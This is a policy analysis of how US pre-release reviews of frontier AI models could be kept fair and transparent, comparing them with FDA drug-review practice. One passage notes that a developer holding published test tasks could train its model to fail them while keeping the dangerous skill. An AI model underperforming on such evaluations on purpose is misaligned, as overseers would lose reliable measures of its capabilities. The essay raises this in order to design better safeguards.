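Publishing refusal letters irregularly creates an opportunity for favoritism. A published refusal can frighten a small company's investors, so an official who chooses which letters to release can hurt one firm and spare another. In early July, AbbVie's refusal letter from April 22 was public while Sobi's from late June was not. The date of the pause explains the difference, but a biased official could have produced the same result deliberately.

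The FDA's planned solution might make this worse. Regulatory Focus' *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* reports that the agency intended to propose a rule in October 2026 to "clarify and expand the discretion" of the commissioner over releasing the letters. Requiring the agency to publish every letter would be safer.

*Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) describes a similar proposal by Gabriela Lenarczyk of the University of Copenhagen and colleagues. The FDA would commit to a publication deadline and add a neutral summary where redactions made a letter unreadable. Companies would mark the exact lines they wanted to hide and justify each one, and the agency would make the final decision. The European Medicines Agency already makes companies justify redactions and usually publishes an account of its refusals.

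*Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (Ulrich and Lurie, 2025) goes further, with 32 recommendations based on 38 interviews and 115 articles. It calls on the FDA to acknowledge that an application exists. The agency has long treated this as confidential, so it also does not disclose whether or why it has put a pending drug into certain programs for faster review. A competitor therefore may not know that another firm has moved ahead of it.

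The public should not have to ask for documents one by one, because agencies can be slow to respond. In fiscal 2024 the FDA finished only 30 percent of complex Freedom of Information Act requests within 20 working days and ended the year with a backlog of 3,967 requests and appeals.

### How much secrecy an AI test needs

AI reviewers have reasons for secrecy that drug reviewers mostly lack. A realistic hacking test may include unfixed software flaws, and publishing it would reveal them to attackers. Publishing would also spoil the test, because a developer that wants to avoid a hold wants a low score on dangerous abilities. If it had the 40 tasks, it could train its model to fail them while keeping the underlying skill. Even an honest developer might train on published tasks by accident, and the score would then partly measure memory.

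Vaccine makers could not have cheated on the FDA's follow-up rule in this way, because the only way to get two months of data is to wait two months. Some AI requirements are similar. If officials require outside experts to spend 200 hours attacking a model's safeguards, a developer that knows this in advance can do little except build better safeguards. Officials can safely publish requirements that a developer can meet only by doing the work. They should keep the test tasks secret for as long as they are using them.

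It is less clear whether officials should publish the exact threshold for review, because doing so could help foreign intelligence services and let a developer design a model to fall just below it. To avoid favoring anyone, officials should disclose it to every developer with a model under review, on the same confidentiality terms, or to none of them.

Officials can also prove later that they did not change a secret threshold to suit a particular firm. Before any review starts, they run the document containing the threshold through a cryptographic hash function, a program that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publish the string. Nobody can feasibly write a different document that produces the same string. When officials release the document, anyone can run it through the same function and check that the strings match.

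The document should also contain a long random number. Otherwise an outsider who knew the rest of the wording could find the threshold by trying all 41 possibilities, from 0 to 40 tasks, until one produced the published string. The method proves only that the threshold stayed the same, not that it was sensible or that officials scored the model honestly.

None of these arguments justifies hiding which models the government reviews, what developers must submit, how long each step may take or what general kinds of problem can cause a hold. An attacker gains nothing from knowing about a 30-day limit. Executive Order 14409 classifies only the benchmarking and the threshold, as Axios pointed out, but the White House has kept the framework secret too.

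The main question about publishing the outcome of a review is when to do it. If officials announced that they were holding an unreleased model because of its hacking skill, thieves would learn which company to target. If they described a safeguard failure in a model already on sale, some users would try to exploit it. These dangers mostly pass once the developer has released the model or fixed the failure, so they justify a delay but not permanent secrecy. The developer should get the full reasons immediately and in confidence, as drug companies do. Anthropic says it was not treated this way in June 2026.

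### A publication schedule

The table applies these distinctions to an invented model, Larkspur 3, under a 30-day limit that pauses while the developer answers a written question.

| When | What officials publish | Entry for Larkspur 3 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any review | The kinds of model covered; the documents a developer must send; time limits and rules for pauses; categories of reason for a hold; the hash of the secret threshold | Published January 4, 2027, naming no model. Reasons for a hold: dangerous cyber skill, weak safeguards, poor protection against theft |
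| Two working days after the decision, or when the developer announces the model if that is later | Every date, including pauses; the types of test; the result, the category of reason and any conditions; the number and kinds of first users | Developer asked about coverage February 15, and officials ruled February 19. Access began March 1. Question about safeguards March 18, answer March 22. Decision April 2: release after a safeguard fix. First users: 22 security firms, 12 utilities and 6 banks. Partner stage ends by April 30 |
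| One year after the decision | The threshold and score, if officials have replaced the test; old tasks whose flaws are fixed; disagreements among reviewers; whether the expected problems occurred | Threshold 12 of 40 tasks; the model solved 15. Officials release 31 tasks and withhold 9 with unfixed flaws. One reviewer had wanted two more weeks of testing. No known attack got past the new safeguard |

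The review of Larkspur 3 took 32 days, including a four-day pause, so officials used 28 of the 30 days they were allowed. A competitor that waited 50 days over a similar safeguard problem, with no recorded pause, could cite this entry and ask why its own review took longer. It could do this without waiting a year or seeing any of the test tasks.

Publication will change what reviewers write. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that companies and the FDA will both write differently now that they know refusal letters may become public. Some of the changes may be improvements, but cautious reviewers could also write more vaguely. The schedule therefore relies mainly on dates, counts and fixed categories of reason, which are harder to make vague than a written explanation.

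Officials should publish the same record for models that developers withdraw or that never get clearance. Otherwise, the published records will omit a firm that gave up after four months of unanswered questions. If the developer has not announced the model, officials may delay publication by up to a year.

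## Choosing who decides, who may contact them and who hears appeals

Even with a deadline and a published standard, someone must judge whether a particular product passes. In the invented review of Larkspur 3, one reviewer wanted two more weeks of testing, but officials cleared the model anyway. A competitor would want to know who made that decision and whether the developer had been in contact with them. If officials had required the extra testing, the developer would have wanted someone else to review the decision.

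### Who decides

Career staff make most decisions at the FDA. They know the subject, stay when administrations change, and don't run for election. But they deal with the same companies for years, which can make them too comfortable with those firms and too wary of unfamiliar ones. Their superiors can also change their incentives. The Fulcrum's *FDA Turmoil*, by a former FDA official and a law professor, describes a plan to pay bonuses to reviewers who bring drugs to market faster. In Carpenter and Grimmer's model, a reward for approving on time led to more bad approvals. A cash bonus could do the same unless reviewers also earned it for refusing a drug promptly.

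A political appointee can weigh things a reviewer can't, such as a war or a shortage, and voters can punish the president who made the appointment. The appointee may also want something else from the applicant, as the White House did when it offered a drug company a fast review in exchange for lower prices.

In AI review, the director of the NSA decides which models are covered. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls this a significant choice because it gives an intelligence agency the lead in evaluating commercial products. The NSA has the security clearances and hacking expertise to run the tests. But it also gathers foreign intelligence, partly by exploiting software flaws, so it has its own use for a model that finds them. Nothing public suggests that this conflict of interest has slowed a review, but a civilian tester such as CAISI would not have it.

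Congress could instead create a commission of, say, five members with staggered terms, whom the president could dismiss only for misconduct. A company would then have to win over three people instead of one. But since 2025 the Supreme Court has let President Trump dismiss members of several such commissions without cause, so a new one might not stay independent for long. A commission also stops working when it has too few members for a quorum, as happened to the Federal Election Commission in 2019 and again in 2025. If models could not be released without review, a president could block every release by not nominating anyone to fill the empty seats.

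#### Advisory committees

An outside panel leaves the decision with the agency but makes it harder for the agency to ignore the evidence. The FDA's advisory committees of doctors, statisticians and other experts hear from the company and the public, then vote on questions the agency has set. In the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings?*, the researcher Leah Rand cites a colleague's study of 298 committee decisions from 2010 to 2021, which found that the FDA followed the committee's recommendation 262 times, or 88 percent.

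That doesn't prove that the committees have much influence, because the FDA usually chooses when to convene one. Suppose officials and outside experts would agree about 80 of 100 applications and disagree about 20. If officials convene a panel for 60 of the 80 and five of the 20, and reject the panel's advice in all five disputed cases, their decisions match the advice in 60 of 65 cases, or 92 percent, even though no panel changed a decision.

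Rand says that the FDA has held fewer of these meetings over the past decade, and that the current administration has canceled nearly all of them and convened ad hoc panels instead. The Fulcrum reports that the FDA added peptide producers to one committee as voting members. The committee then voted to let specialty pharmacies make and sell peptides. An agency can largely choose the advice it gets if it can cancel a panel or pick members for a particular decision.

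Public testimony at the hearings is lopsided too. Rand and colleagues studied 1,481 statements at 161 meetings on drug approvals between 2015 and 2023. Patients and their relatives gave almost half of the statements, and 99 percent of those who had experience with the drug wanted the FDA to approve it. Public health advocates, whose organizations aren't tied to one disease, were the only group that mostly opposed approval (72 percent).

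Forty-three percent of the speakers disclosed a conflict of interest, and those who did were 11 percent more likely to recommend approval than those who disclosed none. For patients, the conflict was usually company-paid travel, since few can afford a weekday trip to Maryland and the company often flies them in. Rand doesn't know why people with bad experiences are missing, and the study can't show that the speakers swayed anyone. But a company has an obvious reason to fly in patients who did well.

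An AI panel would need a rule about when it meets, which could be automatically whenever staff want to hold a model past the deadline or a political official wants to overrule them. Finding members would be difficult because many of the people who know frontier models best have worked for a frontier developer or own shares in one. The agency should appoint members for fixed terms, before anyone knows whose models the panel will consider.

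#### The democratic objection

Insulating experts this much weakens democratic accountability, because voters can't remove them. The decision to release a model that could help both hospitals and hackers is only partly technical. Experts can estimate the risk, but they have no special authority to decide how much of it the public should accept.

I think the objection is right about the standard and wrong about individual cases.

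In the stopping example, the reviewer releases a product once its probability of danger falls below 4 percent. Elected officials should set that limit because it depends on a political judgment about how bad a dangerous release is compared with a week's delay. Whether Larkspur 3's probability of danger is 3 percent or 6 percent is a question of evidence. An official who sets the limit has to apply it to friends and enemies alike, whereas ruling on each model would let the official favor friends.

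Some cases will not fit any standard, such as when a war breaks out while a model is being tested. For these, the law could let a cabinet secretary overrule the staff in a signed order that gives reasons and expires after 30 days. When Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius openly overruled the FDA on Plan B, a judge could examine her decision, whereas earlier pressure on the agency came out only through sworn testimony.

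### Who may contact the reviewers

A rule that keeps politicians away from reviewers can still leave companies free to work closely with them. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two late-stage trials of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, because an early analysis suggested that it would fail. The company later concluded from fuller data that one trial had succeeded at a high dose, and it worked with FDA scientists on how to interpret the results. In November 2020 none of the 11 voting members of an FDA advisory committee accepted that trial as primary evidence that Aduhelm worked, but the agency approved the drug the following June.

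The staffs of two House committees investigated for 18 months and reported in December 2022. They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019, or more than two a week. The FDA kept no record of some contacts, so nobody knows the full number. The FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee, although it included a dissent from an FDA statistician. The FDA considered the drug for nine months under the ordinary standard, then switched to accelerated approval after a three-week review.

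The FDA defended frequent contact with companies as part of its job, and its internal review had found the early contacts appropriate. Reviewers have to talk to a company to understand complicated data, so 115 contacts don't prove favoritism. The missing records are harder to excuse, because without them nobody can establish everything Biogen asked for or whether a smaller company would have received the same help.

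#### Contact logs

A log would have preserved that evidence with little effort. In formal agency hearings, US law forbids private contacts about the merits of a case and requires officials to put any that occur on the public record. A federal appeals court held in 1993 that the ban covers the president and White House staff. Product reviews generally don't count as formal hearings, so a law on AI review would need its own rule on private contacts.

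The logging rule should cover contact from everyone outside the review team, including legislators and the agency's own leaders. FDA officials said that the commissioner's office kept asking about Lilly's KwikPen, and a log limited to lobbyists would have left out those calls. Each entry should record the date, the names, the product and what the caller wanted. A legislator may properly ask why a local company's application is late, so one such entry means little, but eleven in two weeks about the same model would be worth investigating.

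After the Fable 5 shutdown, a log could have shown whether officials had started their own assessment before Amazon's chief executive raised his concerns.

Some people will avoid the log by texting or talking over dinner, so officials should be responsible for recording contacts, since they could lose their jobs for failing to do so. Entries could reveal that a company has an unannounced model, so officials should publish them on the same schedule as the rest of the review record.

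#### Recusal

Federal law bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial stake, and ethics rules generally bar them for a year from matters involving a recent employer. AI review needs a wider rule that also excludes anyone who is negotiating a contract with the developer or opposing the developer in court.

Recusal can make review times uneven, however. Suppose 12 testers need 20 days to examine a model, or 240 tester-days of work. Five of them recently left the leading developer and are recused from reviewing its models. When its next model arrives, the other seven need 34 days and miss a 30-day limit, while a competitor's model still takes 20. Outsiders might well suspect favoritism toward the competitor. The agency could borrow testers, or let the five run standardized tests without interpreting the results.

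#### Joint work

Officials who advise a company before its tests run a smaller risk than officials who help it interpret the results. Before the tests, both sides can commit to what evidence would be enough without knowing the results. The FDA and Biogen worked together after the trials, when both could see which reading of the data favored approval.

*Certified Safe* proposes a safer kind of joint work. While a model is in training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one and run it after training. This would work only if neither side could quietly change the plan once the scores came in.

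### Who hears appeals

The FDA lets a company take a dispute up the agency's chain of command and aims to answer within 30 days. The people who hear these appeals understand the science, but they also supervise the reviewer. A company that plans to submit another product next year may not appeal, to avoid annoying the reviewer or the supervisor.

An appeal of an AI review would have to be faster, because another 30 days would double the wait. A small standing panel of technical staff who took no part in the review could decide it within five working days. The developer would first need the reviewer's reasons in writing to know what to contest.

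Courts are more independent but slower. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets general rules for federal agencies, a judge can strike down an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious." According to The Fulcrum, that includes decisions in which the agency relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem or contradicts its own evidence. A developer's unrelated contract dispute would probably count as an improper factor in a safety review.

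The Petrie-Flom Center article suggests that a drug company could also sue over unequal treatment if the FDA denied it a priority voucher but gave one to a competitor, or moved staff from its application to the competitor's. Since the 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, which may help such a company.

One such claim succeeded in the 1990s. The FDA was reviewing one company's injectable ultrasound agent as a medical device while it put similar products from Bracco and other competitors through the more demanding drug process. In *Bracco Diagnostics v. Shalala* (1997), a federal judge found no good reason for the difference and halted all the reviews, so every company had to wait until the FDA settled on one approach. Barr Laboratories' complaint about slow reviews had failed, but Bracco had an advantage because everyone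 could see which process each product was in.

The Fulcrum points out that a company can sue when a competitor's product is reviewed out of turn, but an ordinary person usually can't sue because they can't show the "actual or imminent" injury that courts require. Courts are therefore more likely to hear complaints that a product came out too late than that one came out too soon.

#### When there is nothing to appeal

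A court has little to review when a process is nominally voluntary. Judges generally consider only final agency action, meaning a decision that completes the agency's process and has legal consequences. When officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, the company agreed, so formally it chose its own launch date. A developer waiting for officials to approve its partners also has little to challenge in court, because no order forbids it to go ahead.

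The executive order also creates no enforceable rights, so a developer can't sue under it if testing runs to day 45. Executive orders routinely disclaim such rights. The disclaimer doesn't cancel rights under statutes or the Constitution, but the developer would have to find one that applies to the delay.

Anthropic received a binding order in June, but Congress has exempted decisions under the main export control law from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act. That left the company mainly with claims that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. It negotiated instead of suing and restored Fable 5 after 19 days, probably much sooner than a full lawsuit would have ended.

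A signed statement on day 30 would give developers something to contest. A court might also consider it final enough to review, which may be a reason officials would rather not write one.

### Constitutional limits on licensing

A mandatory license would give developers a decision they could appeal, but it would raise constitutional questions. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress could probably require approval before release if it drafted the law carefully.

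The hardest questions are about free speech. A rule that makes people get permission before they publish is a prior restraint, which courts often strike down. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them and discuss them with one another, but probably not a model's weights, the learned numbers that only a machine can use.

Mark and Scher draw on a case in which a cryptographer named Bernstein challenged a licensing rule for encryption software. An appeals court protected his readable source code as expression but did not extend that protection to the machine-readable version. The ruling is not binding precedent. Mark and Scher also expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model, and they acknowledge the counterargument that a language model's function can't be separated from what it expresses.

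If the First Amendment does apply, they expect courts to accept an approval system with enough procedural safeguards. The Supreme Court described such safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. A censor must decide within a short, fixed period, and the courts must be able to review a refusal promptly. If judges applied this test to AI, a hold with no time limit could be unconstitutional.

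The president probably can't create a license alone. Mark and Scher argue that Congress would have to pass a new law, because the Supreme Court expects clear authorization for agency decisions of major economic and political importance. Ball and Frazier looked for existing authority in the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense. They found that none of the Act's powers clearly covered forcing a company to hand over a model (*Kicking the Tires*, 2026).

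The Constitution also requires fair procedures before the government takes away something a person is entitled to. Mark and Scher consider this a small risk but advise lawmakers to say what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. They worry more that ordinary rulemaking will be too slow for AI.

### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | Who decides | Protection against favoritism | Likely weak point |
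|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Frazier, May 2026 | The developer, after two or three weeks of testing by CAISI | Technical staff use published, objective evaluations and cannot block release | Other agencies can still apply pressure |
| Cato Institute's fallback | Officials with powers that Congress has defined | Public reasons, a chance to appeal and a limit to significant risks | Congress must agree on which risks count |
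| *Certified Safe* | A regulator, before training and again before release | A specific list of requirements, each with its own experiment | Nobody knows how to write a complete list |
| Amodei's outline, November 2026 | Government agencies or licensed testers, with government power to block | A "well-defined administrative process" and evaluators inside each company | Officials could block models that no outsider has seen |

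Ball and Frazier's scheme gives officials the least power over timing. They expect developers to cooperate because none wants to be blamed for skipping federal tests before a wave of cyberattacks. If CAISI found a serious danger, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could help utilities and local governments prepare. Loesel (2026) supports the same approach in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* and warns that control over release lets an administration extract concessions. In China, a light registration rule for algorithms turned into licensing once regulators began withholding approval over a model's ideology.

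The order President Trump signed a month later gave the leading roles to other agencies. By the end of June, Ball thought it had become an involuntary licensing regime, according to SmarterX. He now wants government-certified auditors to check each company against its own published safety framework, instead of having officials clear each model. Officials would then have fewer chances to delay a launch. But each company would write the standard that auditors hold it to, and officials could favor some auditors over others.

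The Cato Institute would prefer no approval system, but it wants Congress to act because it considers the informal process "essentially undisputable," and a statute would at least define what officials can and cannot do. *Certified Safe* would produce the fullest record, but it would also create more points at which an official could stall, because a developer would need permission to train, agreement on its requirements and a finding that it had met them.

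Amodei's outline would give the government the widest power. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes his view that officials should be able to block both releases and internal training that pose "an unacceptable risk to the public." Parekh calls this close to a license to train. A month earlier, Anthropic had circulated a much narrower draft bill that would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) accused the company of dictating acceptable body counts. Still, a court could more easily check a decision against a numerical limit than against "unacceptable risk," which leaves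 a great deal to the official's judgment.

The outline's embedded evaluators, modeled on bank supervisors, would have roughly the same access as an employee. They could learn things that a visiting tester would miss, but they might also grow close to the people they were judging. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. That criticism is fair for voluntary evaluators but would be weaker if Congress added the blocking power.

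#### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, the White House adviser who had lobbied against the 90-day draft in May, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). His suspicion has some basis, since large developers can afford compliance staff and government testers already know them. Karpf, who wants the industry regulated, also distrusts Amodei's role, pointing out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is currently winning the AI race.

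To show capture by Carpenter and Moss's test, Sacks would have to show that policy had moved away from the public interest and that the industry had deliberately caused the move. A proposal from an interested company does not establish either. The details of the plan also weaken Sacks's claim. An industry that wants protection usually asks Congress to override state laws and limit lawsuits, but Amodei, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), says that states should be free to go further in most areas and that compliance should not shield a company from liability. Blocking models at capability thresholds would also tend to affect the leading developer first.

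The risk of capture would come later, when officials set the thresholds and decide who qualifies as an evaluator. The current system is hardly safer from capture, since a few large developers commented on a framework that their smaller competitors could not read.

### Prospects in Congress

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Stanton reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation, but President Trump could veto it, and an override takes two-thirds of each house. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a veto threat could produce a lighter law aimed at core concerns.

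Any review bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it. The three bills that Amodei endorses (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) deal with China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, not with pre-release review.

The administration could adopt several of these safeguards without waiting for Congress. The executive order does not stop officials from logging contacts, keeping contract negotiators out of reviews, or giving a developer a written objection and five days to contest it.

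## Testing a review system for favoritism

Contact logs and published dates help only if someone uses them to compare how officials treated different firms. A government auditor with a security clearance can read the files. A journalist has to rely on company announcements and what people will tell them. A legislator can question officials in public and, with a committee's backing, demand documents. If one firm waited longer than another, all three have to work out how much of the difference came from the products, the firms' track records and the firms' own delays before they blame favoritism.

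### The records to collect

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Dates of the first inquiry, the complete submission, every question and answer, every pause and the decision | Which side caused each day of waiting |
| The product's risk, as reviewers understood it at the time | Whether the slower product needed more testing |
| The firm's earlier submissions and how they turned out | Whether familiarity could explain a quick review |
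| Contacts from outside the review team | Whether the pace changed after someone called |
| Problems after release | Whether the quick reviews missed more |

The investigator needs these records for every product, including those that officials refused and those that firms withdrew.

Each stage needs its own start and end date. An auditor who measured only the 30-day window would miss the three months that a firm's model then spent with trusted partners. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a guide from the law firm Fenwick, also warns about this delay.

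Risk is harder to record than dates. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, the hacking test also used for GPT-5.6, so the test can't distinguish Astra from a still more dangerous model. OpenAI also worried that Astra had already seen the test material, so it built a new version from 20 newer software flaws. Risk also depends on safeguards, and Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for the strongest GPT-5.6 model. An auditor who compared the two models on hacking skill alone would expect a longer review for Astra, but its better safeguards might justify a shorter one.

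The order's confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) quotes, could also keep an auditor from seeing a developer's documents unless the terms make an exception. The order sets no response times, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes, so the auditor has no official standard for what counts as slow and has to compare firms with one another.

A legislator could get around some of the secrecy by asking for a table of days spent at each stage, with the developers labeled A, B and C. The table would reveal no test tasks or thresholds. With so few developers, though, anyone who follows the industry could probably guess the names from the release dates.

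### How duration analysis works

Carpenter used duration analysis to study drug reviews. For AI reviews, the same method would estimate the hazard, which is the chance of a decision in a given week if none has come yet. If the hazard stays at 20 percent a week, the average wait is five weeks, and if it stays at 25 percent, the average is four. Researchers can then test whether connected firms have a higher hazard than other firms with equally risky products and equally long records.

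The chance of approval usually changes during a review. Carpenter and colleagues assumed that for drugs it starts at zero, rises as evidence comes in, and eventually falls because some drugs will never meet the standard. A deadline would also make it jump just before the deadline date.

In the invented example below, ten models come from developers the reviewers know and ten from newcomers.

| Week | Known firms waiting at the start | Cleared | Chance | Newcomers waiting at the start | Cleared | Withdrawn | Chance |
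|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 10 | 2 | 0 | 20% |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 100% | 8 | 2 | 1 | 25% |
| 4 | 0 | | | 5 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 0 | | | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Officials cleared all ten of the known firms' models but only five of the newcomers'. Three newcomers were still waiting after week five, and two had given up. Reviews of the cleared models took 2.8 weeks on average in both groups, so anyone who looked only at finished reviews would report equal treatment.

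The same thing happens with real data. The approved drugs in Carpenter and colleagues' sample took 24.6 months on average. Including the unapproved drugs, and counting the time they had waited so far, raised the average to 42.2 months and increased the estimated advantage of large firms.

A list of approvals would leave out withdrawn applications, which can represent very long waits. Citeline's *US FDA Inconsistency?* reports that the drug company PTC withdrew its US application for Translarna after 12 years of trying.

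Unfinished reviews are fairly easy to include. A model that has waited five weeks without a decision counts as "still waiting" in each of those weeks and then drops out of the calculation. Withdrawals are harder, because the standard method assumes that a case drops out for reasons unrelated to its chances of approval. Carpenter and colleagues illustrate this with a patient in a medical study who dies in a car wreck, which normally has nothing to do with the treatment. They admit that their own data violate the assumption, since unapproved drugs are worse on average than approved ones. A developer's withdrawal after a month of unanswered questions also violates it, because the delay caused the withdrawal.

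One fix is to treat withdrawal as a separate outcome with its own weekly chance. Carpenter and colleagues considered this but noted that withdrawals from FDA review are often temporary, since companies fix the problem and resubmit. With few cases, an auditor can calculate the result under both extreme assumptions. In the example, 30 percent of the newcomers would still have been waiting after five weeks if officials had been about to clear both withdrawn models, and 50 percent if officials would never have cleared either one. The figure for the known firms is zero, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which assumption is right.

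Carpenter and colleagues knew of only one earlier analysis of FDA review times that included unapproved drugs, a 1995 study by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. An audit of AI reviews would probably also need official access to find the models that were never released.

### What the drug studies measured

The scoping review by Forrest and colleagues covers 15 studies dating from 1990 to 2025. Ten of them, including every study published before 2014, used the speed of review as a main outcome. Only one of the 15 tested its factors against both the speed of a decision and the decision itself.

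The findings on firms' characteristics are mixed partly because the two main research programs disagree. Olson found that these characteristics affected review times, while Forrest and colleagues read Carpenter's published studies as showing little or no effect. Studies within a program sometimes used the same drugs and years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams.

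The studies most consistently found that the FDA generally agrees with its advisory committees, but they differ on what happens when the two disagree. One covering 2010 to 2015 found that in 81 percent of disagreements, the FDA held back a product the committee had supported. Another, which ran to 2021, found that the agency approved drugs more often than its committees had recommended, particularly after negative votes.

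Informal influence is hard to measure, partly because it works through indirect channels. Forrest and colleagues found no study that tested whether officials' moves between the FDA and industry affect approvals, and none on political pressure over approval decisions or on congressional lobbying. But their list omits Barber and Diestre's study of lobbying for speed and scope, and it excludes unpublished work such as the 2004 paper on large firms. The count of 15 therefore depends a good deal on their search and their rules for inclusion.

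Few of the 15 studies took account of the clinical evidence behind each drug. This is a serious gap, because an honest agency should review a drug quickly when its trial results are excellent. Most also found only associations. Forrest and colleagues recommend quasi-experiments, which use situations where something close to chance determined how an agency treated different applicants.

#### Why speed is a poor measure of a decision

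In the stopping example, a reviewer who stops after one clean week instead of four is three weeks faster and releases more than twice as many dangerous products. A study that measured performance by speed would rank this reviewer higher.

Measuring review speed can also miss favoritism that affects the decision rather than its timing. The FDA's 2016 approval of eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, may be an example. The director of the agency's drug center had overruled the scientific review team. Forrest and colleagues report that the director cited a concern that rejecting the drug could threaten the manufacturer's financial viability. A company's finances are unrelated to whether its drug works, though the director may also have had clinical reasons.

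Outcomes after release provide a better test. In the stopping example, an honest reviewer makes the two firms wait different lengths of time but releases their products at similar risks, 3.4 percent for the known firm and 3.2 percent for the newcomer. If the reviewer favors the known firm by stopping after one clean week, that firm's products are released at a 7.7 percent risk and should later prove dangerous more than twice as often as the newcomer's.

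An auditor would need about 400 releases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, and no AI review system will have that many soon. Auditors could instead count smaller and more frequent failures, such as working jailbreaks found in the first 90 days. They would need to adjust for each model's popularity, because people try harder to break popular models.

### Why twelve reviews are too few

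Suppose officials have reviewed six models from favored firms and six from others. The favored firms waited 20 days on average and the others 30. In each group the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the waits vary, is 10 days. The usual test divides the gap by the amount that chance alone would typically produce:

t = 10 / (10 × √(1/6 + 1/6)) = 1.7

With 12 reviews, the p-value is about 0.11, which means that if officials treated both groups alike, chance would still produce a gap of 10 days or more about 11 percent of the time. Researchers usually require less than 5 percent, so they would not call this difference statistically significant.

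The audit's data fit anything from a 3-day disadvantage for the favored firms to a 23-day advantage, so they would not rule out favoritism even if an agency announced that the audit had found no evidence of it. If the true advantage were 10 days, a test with six reviews per group would detect it only about one time in three. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 17 reviews per group. If the first 12 reviews took a year, the rest would take almost two more, and by then the officials and the rules might have changed.

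The FDA studies covered hundreds of drugs. With 250 reviews in each group and the same spread in review times, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an advantage of 2.5 days. The advantage would have to be about 18 days, more than half of the executive order's 30-day window, for them to have the same chance with six reviews in each group.

A significant result wouldn't establish favoritism either. In the stopping example, the newcomer waits three weeks longer than the known firm even though the reviewer is honest, and with enough reviews that difference would be highly significant.

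### Methods for small numbers

#### Matched pairs

Much of the spread in waiting times comes from differences between the models. An auditor can remove some of it by pairing each favored firm's model with a similar one from another firm, ideally a firm that has made about as many earlier submissions. The table pairs the 12 invented reviews this way.

| What the two models have in common | Favored firm's wait | Other firm's wait | Difference |
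|---|---|---|---|
| Minor update to a cleared model | 7 days | 22 days | 15 days |
| Update that adds new tools | 12 days | 17 days | 5 days |
| New model, low hacking score | 16 days | 34 days | 18 days |
| New model, medium hacking score | 24 days | 26 days | 2 days |
| New model, high hacking score | 28 days | 43 days | 15 days |
| New model, high score and weak safeguards | 33 days | 38 days | 5 days |

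The averages are still 20 and 30 days, but now the other firm waited longer in every pair. If officials had no favorites, each pair would be like a coin toss. The chance of all six coming out the same way would then be 2 in 64, or about 3 percent.

Whoever makes the pairs shouldn't know how long the reviews took. Otherwise they could match the same 12 models to produce the answer they wanted. Pairing also can't correct for a difference that separates all the favored firms from all the others. If every favored firm is experienced and every other firm is new, no fair pairs exist, and the auditor has to examine the files.

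#### Blind re-scoring

An auditor can remove the developers' names and the outcomes from the files of finished cases, then give the files to testers who took no part in the original reviews. The testers say which questions they would have asked, how many days they would have needed and whether they would have released the model. If they estimate about 20 days for each of two models, but officials took 19 days on the first and 41 on the second, the auditor knows to read the second file closely.

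Testers may recognize a famous model from its test results or writing style, so they should write down which company they think built it. If they guess right far more often than chance, the re-scoring wasn't blind.

A stronger version is a true experiment. The auditor writes one invented submission and gives it to 20 testers, ten of whom see a leading developer's name on it and ten a newcomer's. Any consistent difference in what the two groups ask for must come from the name. This would measure the testers' leanings, including an innocent preference for a firm they know, but it would miss political pressure, such as a phone call from a senior official.

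#### Timelines and political events

Suspicious dates are easy to find, but they are very weak evidence of favoritism unless something shows that the events were coordinated. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI began its phased release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the same day the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Anthropic's Mythos. The shared date could suggest that the government was clearing the way for one company while punishing its rival, but OpenAI had announced two days earlier that it judged Astra's safeguards good enough and planned to release it soon.

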